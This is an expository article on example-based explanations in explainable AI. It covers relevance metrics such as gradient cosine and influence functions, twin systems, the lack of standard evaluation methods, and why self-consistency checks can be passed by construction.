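# Evaluating explanations by example: what self-consistency checks miss about users' satisfaction and understanding

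## What an explanation by example is

An explanation by example, or example-based explanation, accounts for a model's output by presenting other cases. For example, an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, might label a photograph "cat" and display three other cat photographs from the labelled pictures it learned from. This implies that the new picture got its label because it resembles older pictures with that label. A bank could justify refusing a loan in the same way, using the files of past customers.

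Explanations by example are part of explainable AI (XAI), the field concerned with making the outputs of complex models understandable to people. Its best-known methods mark the parts of an input that most affected the output, for instance by colouring pixels or words. An explanation by example instead shows other cases alongside the input. People learn and argue from examples in everyday life, which is why Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), call the approach natural and intuitive.

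Explanation by example is also called record-based, instance-based or case-based explanation, according to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a literature review. The bank example shows the privacy risk, since a past customer's file discloses that customer's data. Some methods generate artificial examples instead of retrieving real ones. Poché and colleagues favour retrieval because a real photograph is realistic by definition, while a generated one may not be.

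### The formal definition

The definition of Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, starts from a training set $\mathcal{D} = \{z_1, \dots, z_N\}$. Each training case $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ pairs an input $x_i$, such as a picture, with its label $y_i$. A model $f$ receives a test input $x_{\text{test}}$ and outputs a predicted label $\hat{y}_{\text{test}} = f(x_{\text{test}})$. A relevance metric $R$ takes two cases and returns a number, which is higher the more relevant one case is to the other. The explanation is the training case with the highest score:

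$$\bar{z} = \arg\max_{z \in \mathcal{D}} R(z_{\text{test}}, z), \qquad z_{\text{test}} = (x_{\text{test}}, \hat{y}_{\text{test}}).$$

If the program displays three examples, it picks the three training cases with the highest scores. The label in $z_{\text{test}}$ is the model's prediction, whether or not it is correct. If the model outputs "cat" for a photograph of a small dog, the program looks for training cases relevant to that photograph when it is labeled "cat".

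The definition puts no condition on the metric $R$. A metric that always gave the top score to the brightest picture in the training set would satisfy the definition, but its explanations would be useless. The usefulness of an explanation by example therefore depends on the choice of metric, and choosing well is difficult because researchers have no established test of what makes an example good.

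### Kinds of example

*Comparables XAI* (2026) lists prototypes, nearest neighbours and counterfactual examples as the typical forms of explanation by example. Influential cases are a fourth form, and each form suits a different question.

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, imagine a farmer who asks why software predicts a yield of 23 tons of grass for the coming week. One explanation is a similar past case. Week 12 of two years ago had similar weather and fertiliser use, and it yielded 22.5 tons. If the farmer had hoped for more and asks why the figure isn't higher, a counterfactual case describes what would have to differ for the output to differ. For example, with twice the fertiliser, the yield would be 28 tons. A semi-factual case instead describes a change that would make no difference, such as that even with twice the fertiliser, the yield would be 23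 tons. Knowing this, the farmer could avoid using extra fertiliser, which would save money and limit pollution of the local river.

For a classifier, the simplest counterfactual case is the training input closest to the test input among those to which the model gives another label:

$$x_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_{x \in X_{\text{train}},\; f(x) \neq f(x_{\text{test}})} \text{dist}(x_{\text{test}}, x).$$

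For the cat photograph, a counterfactual might be a real picture of a fox in the same pose. Most counterfactual methods generate the case instead, and Poché and colleagues are surprised that so little work uses real ones.

A prototype is a case that represents a whole class or dataset well. A few prototypes, perhaps including a tabby facing the camera, can show someone what the cats in the training data generally look like. A method can select prototypes without using the test picture, and most methods do so without using the model either. Some methods add "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly, perhaps a hairless cat.

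Influential cases are training cases that affected a model's prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if a given case had been missing from the training set. In one of their illustrations, a model has to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and a training image of a 7 surprisingly harms the prediction on a test image of a 7. The two 7s differ so much in the features the model uses that learning from the first lowers the probability of the right label for the second.

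A good example of one kind can be a bad example of another. The fox works as a counterfactual explanation, but using it as a similar case would amount to calling the animal a cat because it looks like this fox. A prototype may look little like the picture in question. An influential case may come from another class or count against the output that the user wants explained.

### Relevance metrics: comparing inputs and embeddings

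The simplest metrics compare the inputs themselves. To a computer, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, and such a list is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The nearest neighbour of a test picture is the training picture whose point lies closest to it. Write $\phi(z)$ for the list of numbers that stands for a case; here $\phi(z) = x$, the raw input. Hanawa and colleagues consider three ways to compare two lists:

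$$R_{\ell_2}(z, z') = -\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z') \rVert^2, \qquad R_{\cos}(z, z') = \frac{\langle \phi(z), \phi(z') \rangle}{\lVert \phi(z) \rVert \, \lVert \phi(z') \rVert}, \qquad R_{\text{dot}}(z, z') = \langle \phi(z), \phi(z') \rangle.$$

The first is squared distance, with a minus sign so that the nearest case scores highest. The second, cosine similarity, measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitudes. The third, the dot product, multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so both a shared direction and greater magnitude can raise the score.

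When these formulas use raw inputs, they don't depend on the model $f$, so replacing the classifier with a completely different one would still give the same three cats. Hanawa and colleagues include such metrics only as naive baselines.

A second family of metrics uses the model by changing $\phi$. A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the new list on. The list that leaves an inner ("hidden") layer is an embedding of the input. Training adjusts the weights so that the last embedding separates the classes well, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to have nearby embeddings. The metrics use either $\phi(z) = h^{\text{last}}$, the embedding one step before the output, or the embeddings of all hidden layers joined into one list. Poché and colleagues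 trace the idea to a 1999 paper by Caruana and colleagues, who measured distance on a network's last hidden units.

Even with the embedding fixed, the choice of formula matters. For example, a toy network's embeddings might have only two numbers, with a test picture at (1, 1) and three training pictures as candidates to explain it.

| Training picture | Embedding | Squared distance | Cosine | Dot product |
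|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | **0.25** | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| B | (3, 3) | 8 | **1.00** | 6 |
| C | (9, 0) | 65 | 0.71 | **9** |

A user would see example A with distance, B with cosine and C with the dot product, even though the model, test picture and training data are the same.

### Relevance metrics: comparing gradients

The third family compares cases by how they would change a model during training. Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the correct label. The gradient of the loss on one case lists, for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable weights), how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves the parameters slightly against the gradient, so the gradient shows how training on that case would change the model.

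Write $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$ for the gradients of the loss on the test case, with its predicted label, and on a training case. After a step of small size $\eta$ on the training case, the loss on the test case falls by about $\eta \langle g_{\text{test}}, g_{\text{train}} \rangle$. That dot product is itself a relevance metric: a training case scores high if learning from it would strengthen the model's present output on the test case. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients gives the gradient cosine,

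$$R_{\text{GC}}(z_{\text{test}}, z_{\text{train}}) = \frac{\langle g_{\text{test}}, g_{\text{train}} \rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{test}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{train}} \rVert},$$

so that a training case can't win merely by having a very large gradient.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought into machine learning from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a training case altogether. The direct method would be to delete the case, retrain the model and look at the difference, but nobody can afford to do that for every case in a large training set. Koh and Liang instead give a case $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss and work out how the best parameters $\hat{\theta}$ shift:

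$$\frac{d\hat{\theta}}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat{\theta}).$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which captures how strongly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. Each case starts with weight $1/N$, so deleting one amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/N$. Combining this with the gradient on the test case shows that deletion raises the test loss by roughly $\frac{1}{N} \langle g_{\text{test}}, H^{-1} g_{\text{train}} \rangle$. The factor $1/N$ is the same for every training case and has no effect on their ranking, so Hanawa and colleagues drop it:

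$$R_{\text{IF}}(z_{\text{test}}, z_{\text{train}}) = \langle g_{\text{test}}, H^{-1} g_{\text{train}} \rangle.$$

Under this convention, a positive score means that the training case supported the prediction, so removing the case should lower the model's confidence (*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, 2020). Koh and Liang's score has the opposite sign because it measures the effect of adding weight to the case.

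The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss of a deep neural network isn't, so the formula is only an approximation there. The Hessian also has almost five trillion entries for a network with 2.2 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by computing only its products with particular vectors. Two variants change the formula slightly. Relative influence rescales the gradients with the Hessian, then takes their cosine instead of their dot product. The Fisher kernel replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix.

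### Twin systems

One common design that uses a relevance metric is the twin system, in which a neural network makes the prediction and a separate nearest-neighbour search supplies the examples. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe a network that predicts house prices accurately but does not explain its predictions. Its twin is a case-based reasoning system, a program that handles a new problem by looking up similar old ones. The twin searches the same records of past sales, weighting features such as size and location according to what the network has learned. A buyer sees the network's predicted price alongside the prices of the most similar houses.

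Keane and Kenny define a twin system by five conditions. It combines a network with a case-based technique, the two run as separate modules, and they share one dataset. The case-based technique uses some description of what the network has learned, typically its feature weights. The network makes all the predictions, and the case-based technique provides all the explanations. This definition excludes many hybrids, such as pipelines in which a network only extracts features for a case-based system that makes the prediction. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and read 90 papers in full, of which 34 described true twins, the earliest from 1999.

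The neighbours a search finds depend on which values it takes from the network. Many methods use activations, the numbers in an embedding. Keane and colleagues prefer contributions, each of which is an activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the predicted class. Their search finds neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the test case on the basis of similar features.

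*Interpretable by Design* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) describes a "wrapper box" that, in its nearest-neighbour version, takes the embedding from the network's second-to-last layer, finds the five nearest training cases and outputs their majority label. The displayed cases therefore determined the label. They explain the wrapper box's decision, but the network that produced the embedding remains opaque. In a twin system, the network determines the label before the search begins, so whether the neighbours reflect its reasons is an open question.

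### Faithfulness, plausibility and the people involved

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two, since an explanation can have either without the other. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst outcome. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies.

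Examples are easy to misread. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round, where a person may think the model matched them by colour when it used shape. Neighbours in pixel space can also look entirely convincing even though the model played no part in selecting them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals.

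What people want from an explanation depends on who they are. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) distinguish five classes of stakeholder in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, and *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses the same five to discuss the EU's AI Act. Users, such as doctors and loan officers, work with the system's outputs and need to know how far to trust them. Developers build the system and want to check that it works as intended and to improve it. Affected parties, such as patients and loan applicants, live with the decisions and care most about fairness. Deployers decide to put a system into use. A hospital manager who does this wants the staff to accept the system and the law to permit it. Regulators, among whom Langer and colleagues include lawyers, politicians and ethicists, set the rules and want to be able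 to establish who is to blame for a mistake. One person can belong to several classes, such as a user who is also affected by the system's outputs.

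## Why there is no established way to evaluate them

When Keane and Kenny surveyed twin systems in 2019, they also looked for evidence that showing cases makes a model easier for people to interpret. Under the heading "The Embarrassment of User Testing", they reported finding fewer than five papers with adequate user tests. It is fairer to compare this count with the 90 papers they read in full than with all 1,102 search results, because they judged most of those by title and abstract alone. Even the 1999 paper by Caruana and colleagues, which later authors regularly cite for the idea, reported no user trials.

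A year later, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, reviewed ways to evaluate explanations without human participants. They split the quality of an explanation into four properties. Clarity means that the explanation gives a single rationale and that similar cases get similar rationales. Parsimony means it is compact. Completeness means it contains enough information to work out the model's output, and soundness means it is true to the model. For each type of explanation, they noted whether each property holds by definition, can be measured with a general metric, or has no available metric.

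| Property | Examples for one output | Examples for the whole model | Feature attributions for one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Unavailable | Holds by definition | Metric exists |
| Parsimony | Holds by definition | Holds by definition | Holds by definition |
| Completeness | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Soundness | Unavailable | Unavailable | Metric exists |

Markus and colleagues found no metric for any property of explanations by example, and wrote that they did "not know of any example-based evaluation methods". They probably overstated the gap, because their search was not systematic and they considered only metrics that work for any model and any task. Parsimony, one of these properties, holds only if people can understand the example itself, which they might not be able to do if it is a patient's 300-page file.

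In 2023, Poché and colleagues concluded that any evaluation of examples should include a user study, and that such studies were lacking, although they cite several in which people found examples more convincing than other formats. But an explanation can convince people without showing how the model works. Poché and colleagues also thought it unclear whether people could make good use of influential cases.

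### The metrics available in 2025

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) compiled the fullest recent inventory of metrics in *Unifying VXAI*, where VXAI stands for the evaluation of explainable AI. They found 362 publications that introduced or modified a metric, and sorted the metrics, all of which work without human participants, into 41 groups. By their count, 25 groups apply to examples, the same number as for feature attributions. For 10 of those 25, however, they found no reported use with examples and only considered it possible, so the equal counts don't show that the gap has closed.

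Of the 15 groups of metrics with reported uses, nine mainly evaluate counterfactual cases. They measure, for instance, how close a counterfactual is to the original input, whether the model gives it a different label, and whether it changes only things that a person could change, such as a loan applicant's savings but not their age. Some of these metrics check whether a case is realistic, which is useful for generated cases, but real cases from the training data pass easily.

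Another five groups measure general properties: how many examples the user sees, how many inputs the method can explain, how long it takes, whether it gives the same examples when run twice, and whether similar inputs get similar examples. A method could do well on all five while showing irrelevant pictures. The last group tests influential cases by changing the training data and retraining the model. Dembinsky and colleagues found only two publications that proposed such a test.

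Few methods therefore exist for judging whether the three cats are good similar cases. The closest one checks whether the model gives them the same label as the new photograph.

Most of the 10 unconfirmed groups come from work on feature attributions. In one, researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned. The same test makes sense for examples, and neighbours in pixel space would fail it because they don't depend on the network. Dembinsky and colleagues left out papers that only reused an existing metric, so they may have missed earlier uses of such a test on examples.

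The two most popular groups of evaluation methods don't apply to explanations by example. The first, with 119 references, compares explanations with a known or human-made answer. The second, with 75, changes the input features that an explanation marks as important and measures the effect on the output.

### No reference answer

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its outputs with the correct labels. Testing an explanation the same way would require the correct explanation to compare it with. Markus and colleagues point out that nobody has it, because nobody knows the model's real inner workings.

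Researchers can partly get around this for feature attributions. They can ask people to outline the cat in a photograph and check whether the highlighted pixels fall inside the outline, although this tests plausibility more than faithfulness. They can also blank out the highlighted pixels and see whether the model still outputs "cat". Neither method carries over easily to examples. With 50,000 training pictures, there are about 20 trillion ways to choose three, and no person could say which three the model relied on. It may not have relied on any three in particular, since all 50,000 helped to set its weights. Researchers also can't blank out the examples, because they aren't part of the input.

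Researchers have tried several substitutes for a reference answer. One is to explain a model whose reasoning is already known, such as a small decision tree, which reaches its output through a short series of yes-or-no questions. Dembinsky and colleagues think this could work for explanations by example but would be hard to automate. A method that does well on such a model might also still fail on a large neural network. Another is to compare an explanation method with one that people already trust, but if both share a bias, they will agree and both be wrong.

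A third option is to train several models on the same data and compare their explanations. DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky and colleagues work, warns in its online catalogue of metrics that it is unclear whether explanations should agree across models. Two networks might both label the photograph "cat", one because of the ears and the other because of the fur, in which case they could produce different examples and both be right.

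The lack of a reference answer is most serious for similar cases and prototypes. For counterfactuals, the definition determines the correct answer once someone has chosen a distance measure, and a computer can find it by searching the whole training set, but there is no established basis for choosing the measure. For influential cases, retraining the model without a case provides a reference answer in principle, but this takes a lot of computation.

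### Different aims and different readers

Markus and colleagues suggest that evaluation of examples lagged behind because there were few methods and the methods had different aims. The first reason is doubtful, since Poché and colleagues tabulate 25 methods from 2020 or earlier for finding similar, contrastive, influential or prototypical cases. Many of these suit only particular kinds of model, though, and Markus and colleagues were interested in methods that work for any model.

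The second reason is stronger, because a property that is good in one kind of example can be bad in another. A short distance from the original input is good in a counterfactual but bad in a semi-factual, which Poché and colleagues define as the farthest case with the same output. No single score can therefore work for all examples, but researchers can design a separate test for each kind, as they have for counterfactuals, whose aim is easy to state. The aim of a similar case is much harder to state, since it might be to reveal the model's reasons, to reassure the user or to expose a mistake.

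The value of an example also depends on what the reader knows. Keane and Kenny describe a network that labels a handwritten 6 as a 0. Its twin shows the nearest training images, which look like 6s but carry the label "0". A developer who knows that training data often contains wrong labels will see at once what happened and can correct the labels. The same examples are just as faithful when shown to someone who assumes that the labels are right, but they may baffle that person or suggest that the network has detected something subtle about the handwriting.

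Poché and colleagues go further and argue that people can't draw conclusions from examples without deep knowledge of the dataset. That seems too strong for cat photographs, which anyone can recognise, but it is plausible for loan files or medical records. Even with cats, a user who sees three pictures doesn't know how typical they are. There might be 5,000 others just as close, or these might be the only cats in the dataset. So the results of a user study with one group may not hold for another. A test of faithfulness doesn't have this problem, because it concerns only the model and the examples.

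Finally, faithfulness and plausibility can conflict. Suppose the program explains the label "cat" with three pictures of sofas. The metric may have picked irrelevant pictures, or it may have correctly shown that the model learned to recognise sofas, because most cats in the training data were sitting on them. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people can't confidently tell these situations apart by looking at an explanation. Users would probably give the sofas a low rating either way, even though in the second situation the explanation has exposed a serious fault in the model.

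The two qualities conflict when the model reasons differently from a person, which is also when an explanation is most needed. Dembinsky and colleagues would put faithfulness first, since a clear explanation is of little use if it describes the model wrongly.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the usual way to classify evaluations, which distinguishes three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is. The table applies the levels to a bank that explains its loan decisions with past cases.

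| Level | Participants and task | Possible test at the bank | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | No people; a formula stands in for quality | A program checks whether similar applicants get similar examples | Computing time |
| Human-grounded | Lay people; a simplified task | Volunteers study past cases, then predict the model's decision on an invented applicant | Recruitment, payment and often ethics approval |
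| Application-grounded | The intended users; the real task | Loan officers handle applications with and without the examples | Experts' time, careful design and often ethics approval |

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks for human-grounded tests. Participants can choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. The first task measures only what people prefer, while the other two have correct answers that researchers can check by running the model.

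Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they directly measure how well the system serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want these tests to include human explanations as a baseline. At the bank, such a test would check whether the program's examples help loan officers as much as cases picked by an experienced colleague.

Developers often stop at the first level because formulas are much faster than ratings by people. To compare ten relevance metrics on 1,000 photographs, a team would have to evaluate 10,000 explanations. A person who spent 30 seconds rating each one would need more than 80 hours. A program could apply a simple formula to all of them in minutes, and again whenever the team changed the model. Markus and colleagues call repeated testing on people inefficient for this reason. They also consider formulas more objective, because the results of a user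 study depend on who takes part.

According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, however, functionally grounded tests are most appropriate when human experiments have already validated the kind of model or measure involved. A formula that scores examples by their similarity to the input is informative if earlier studies found that more similar examples help people more. Few such studies exist for explanations by example, as Keane and Kenny and later Poché and colleagues complained. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow formulas when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. The first exception is reasonable for a new relevance metric, but not for twin systems, which have existed since 1999.

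Evaluating examples with formulas can also be circular. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that many methods search for examples that score well on some measure, and that researchers may then use the same measure to evaluate the result. In that case, a high score mainly shows that the search worked.

### Is a single standard needed?

Perhaps nobody should expect a standard test, because what makes an explanation good depends on its purpose. Markus and colleagues list three reasons to want explanations in health care: to check that a model has other desirable qualities, such as fairness; to help clinicians justify decisions to patients and colleagues; and to discover something new about a disease. It would be odd to judge explanations for such different purposes by the same score. A researcher looking for new risk factors might welcome a surprising example and spend hours on it, while a doctor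 at the bedside needs something quick and clear.

This reply is right about a single score for all purposes, but a bank that knows exactly what its explanations are for may still have to choose between two methods. If each method's inventor tested it with a different measure, the published results won't help the bank decide. Classifiers also serve many purposes, yet researchers can compare them on shared test sets.

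Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, looked for criteria that would allow such comparisons. They analysed 15 earlier surveys and extracted eleven usable criteria, ranging from the model's accuracy to users' satisfaction measured by questionnaire. They found no threshold for an acceptable result on any of these criteria. Each researcher decides which criterion to use and what score is good enough.

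Löfström and colleagues propose "appropriate trust" as a common measure. It is close to appropriate reliance, and it means that users accept the model's correct outputs and reject its mistakes. The measure has the advantage of being based on what people do, and it makes sense for most systems that help people decide. The bank could use it to find out which of the two methods helps its loan officers more, but without a threshold, it still wouldn't know whether the better method was good enough to use. The measure also suits some purposes poorly, such as explaining a refusal to an applicant, who doesn't decide whether to accept the output.

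Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest finding out how far criteria differ between applications. They imagine a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method, where each entry records how well people did the task with that method. If two rows looked alike, a result for one task would probably hold for the other. Filling in the table would be expensive, since even ten tasks and ten methods would take 100 studies in real applications. Researchers could save money by first using simpler human-grounded experiments to test guesses about which tasks belong together. Doshi-Velez and Kim guess, for example, that preventing medical errors at the bedside resembles moderating posts on social media, because both require a quick decision about a single case.

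## Self-consistency checks and how they are passed by construction

Filling in that table would take years. The quickest option for a developer who has to choose a relevance metric this month is a self-consistency check, which tests whether the examples agree with the model's own output or with its internal representation of the data. A program can compute the result from the model and the training data, without asking users or retraining the model. If the model outputs "cat" and the program displays three cats, the explanation passes the simplest such check.

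A pass may mean very little, though. A method passes a check by construction when its way of selecting examples guarantees the result, whatever the model has learned. For example, a program that responded to every output of "cat" by showing three random training pictures with that label would pass every time, even if someone replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

### Four forms of the check

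The simplest self-consistency check compares labels. An explanation passes if the top-scoring training case, $\bar{z} = (\bar{x}, \bar{y})$, has the same label as the one predicted for the test input, so that $\bar{y} = \hat{y}_{\text{test}}$. A relevance metric's score is the share of test inputs whose explanations pass.

A stricter check compares subclasses. Researchers merge several classes into one, such as cats and frogs into "animal", and train the model only on the merged labels. They then check whether the example displayed for a cat is another cat. An example that matches the model's output can fail this check, because frogs are also labeled "animal".

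Researchers can also measure how typical the examples are. They build a prototype of the predicted class, such as an average picture of a cat, and compute each example's distance from it, with shorter distances counting as better.

The last form uses a nearest-neighbour classifier as a stand-in for the model. The classifier labels each test input by a majority vote among its $k$ nearest training cases, and researchers count how often the vote matches the model's output. If $k = 1$, the vote is the label of the top example, so the check is the same as the label comparison.

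In research on language models, self-consistency instead means that a model's answer and its written explanation fit together, for instance because both depend on the same words of the question. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness measure only self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained models to be more self-consistent, but the gains largely disappeared under a different method of measuring which words mattered. Whether users benefit is an open question. These written explanations contain no training cases, so the four checks on examples don't apply to them.

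### Three tests for relevance metrics

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 relevance metrics using the label and subclass comparisons and a third test of a different kind. They call all three tests minimal requirements, meaning that a metric that fails any of them is unsuitable for finding similar cases.

The model randomisation test catches metrics that ignore the model. Adebayo and colleagues devised it in 2018 for methods that highlight pixels. For one test input, the metric ranks the whole training set twice, once with the trained model and once with a model that has random weights. The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A metric on raw pixels always fails because it doesn't use the model, so the correlation is 1.

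The identical class test is the label comparison. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly assigned each class in a dataset to one of two new classes, so that no metric could benefit from a sensible grouping such as animals and vehicles. They counted only test inputs that the model labelled correctly.

They regard the randomisation test as a test of faithfulness and the other two as tests of plausibility. A user who reads that a picture shows a cat because it resembles a picture of a dog will suspect a mistake and may start to ignore the model even when it is right.

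The experiments covered six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10), questions (TREC), news stories (AGNews) and two tables of numerical measurements (Vehicle and Segment). For each dataset, Hanawa and colleagues used a logistic regression (a simple model without hidden layers) and at least one neural network, making 13 combinations of dataset and model. For each combination, they trained the model on part of the data, drew 500 test cases at random and scored every training case for each test case. They repeated this procedure ten times. The table gives the average results for nine of the metrics.

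| Relevance metric | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last embedding | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all embeddings | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last embedding | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
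| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | **0.996** | **0.753** |

Hanawa and colleagues concluded that only gradient cosine does well on all three tests, and they recommend it for practical use. Its lead on the subclass test depends on which models are averaged. The average for gradient cosine covers all 13 models, but the averages for embeddings cover only the seven neural networks, because logistic regression has no embeddings. On those seven networks, gradient cosine averages 0.72, slightly below the 0.74 for cosine on all embeddings.

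The latter metric failed the randomisation test because its correlations on MNIST (0.78) and Segment (0.77) were too high, although they were much lower on the other datasets. The line between passing and failing is somewhat arbitrary, since cosine on the last embedding passed with a correlation of 0.60 on Segment.

One news story shows what these differences look like to a user. Its headline reported that John Kerry had widened his lead in a Californian poll, and the network correctly classified it as world news. Gradient cosine picked a story about a poll in which George W. Bush led Kerry, while influence functions picked a sports story about the death of a Greek judoka. Most people would prefer the Bush story, but plain cosine on the raw inputs, which doesn't use the network, also picked it.

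### Why large gradients sink influence functions

On the CIFAR10 network, influence functions found an example of the predicted class for only 10% of test images, the rate expected from a random choice among ten equally common classes.

Hanawa and colleagues trace the problem to the dot product. Influence functions, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product can all be written in the form

$$R(z_{\text{test}}, z_{\text{train}}) = \lVert \phi(z_{\text{test}}) \rVert \, \lVert \phi(z_{\text{train}}) \rVert \, \cos\big(\phi(z_{\text{test}}), \phi(z_{\text{train}})\big),$$

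where $\phi$ is the gradient of the loss, rescaled in the first two metrics. The length (or norm) of the test gradient is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends on the length of the training gradient and on the angle. Suppose the test gradient has length 1. A training gradient that also has length 1 and points almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.9, scores 0.9. Another that has length 50 and is nearly unrelated, with a cosine of 0.05, scores 2.5 and wins.

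Most training cases with long gradients are ones the model predicts badly. In a logistic regression with two classes, a training case whose correct label gets a probability of 1% has a gradient 99 times as long as a similar case whose correct label gets 99%. Badly predicted cases are often mislabelled or ambiguous. Hanawa and colleagues found that such extreme cases were rare in the CIFAR10 data, but the three metrics repeatedly selected them for test images of every class.

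Taking the cosine removes the effect of gradient length and often helps a great deal. For influence functions, it raised the same-class score from 0.09 to 0.82 on the MNIST network and from 0.24 to 1.00 on the AGNews network. But on the CIFAR10 network the score only rose from 0.10 to 0.12, so gradient length can't fully explain the low score there.

*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a model that tells dogs from fish. A few ambiguous, high-loss training images kept appearing as explanations for many different test images. Relative influence, which takes the cosine, mostly removed them. The average similarity between a test image and its two examples was 0.74 with relative influence and 0.50 with ordinary influence functions.

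Nematov and colleagues also planted rules in a set of text messages, such as giving every message in French the label "spam", and confirmed that the model had learned them. They then explained messages that fell under a rule and measured what share of the displayed examples fell under the same rule. With two examples per message, the share was 76% for influence functions and 20% for relative influence. The messages that revealed a rule tended to have a high loss, so relative influence, which suppresses outliers, also suppressed the evidence of what the model had learned.

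A low score on the same-class test is therefore evidence against using influence functions to find similar cases, as Hanawa and colleagues did. It is much weaker evidence of how well the functions find influential cases, since these may legitimately come from another class.

### Why gradient cosine passes the same-class test

For logistic regression, the success of gradient cosine follows from algebra. The model multiplies an input $x$ by one list of weights per class and converts the resulting sums into probabilities $p$. The residual on a case with label $y$ is

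$$r = p - e_y,$$

where $e_y$ is a list with a 1 in the position of the label and 0 everywhere else. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and the label is A, the residual is $(-0.3, 0.3)$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of class $c$ is the residual for that class times the input, $r_c\,x$. Summing over the classes gives the dot product of two gradients,

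$$\langle g, g' \rangle = \sum_c r_c\, r'_c\, \langle x, x' \rangle = \langle r, r' \rangle \langle x, x' \rangle,$$

and dividing by their lengths gives

$$R_{\text{GC}} = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x').$$

The second factor compares the raw inputs and does not depend on the model. With two classes, the first factor barely depends on it either. If $p$ is now the probability of A alone, the residual is $(1-p)(-1, 1)$ for a case with label A and $p\,(1, -1)$ for a case with label B. The probability affects only the residual's length, which does not change the cosine. So $\cos(r, r')$ is $+1$ when the two labels are equal and $-1$ when they differ.

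Many kinds of input, such as pixel brightness or word counts, have no negative values, so $\cos(x, x')$ is never negative. Every training case with the predicted label then scores zero or more, and every case with the other label scores zero or less. If at least one case with the predicted label overlaps with the test input, the top example has the predicted label. None of this depends on the weights, so it holds before training as well as after.

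In a small example, the test input is $(1, 2)$, the model predicts A, and there are two training cases.

| Training input | Label | $\cos(x, x')$ | $\cos(r, r')$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | A | 0.8 | +1 | **0.8** |
| (1, 2) | B | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The second training case is identical to the test input but gets the lowest possible score. A user would see $(2, 1)$ and not learn that the only exact match in the data has the opposite label. This ranking makes sense as a measure of influence, because training on the identical case would push the model away from A more strongly than training on any other case. But it is a poor way to choose similar cases to show users, because it leaves out the most similar one.

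If a developer shifts the features so that some are negative, the guarantee can fail. A training input of $(-1, -2)$ with label B would score $-1 \times -1 = 1$ and rank first, although it is the exact opposite of the test input.

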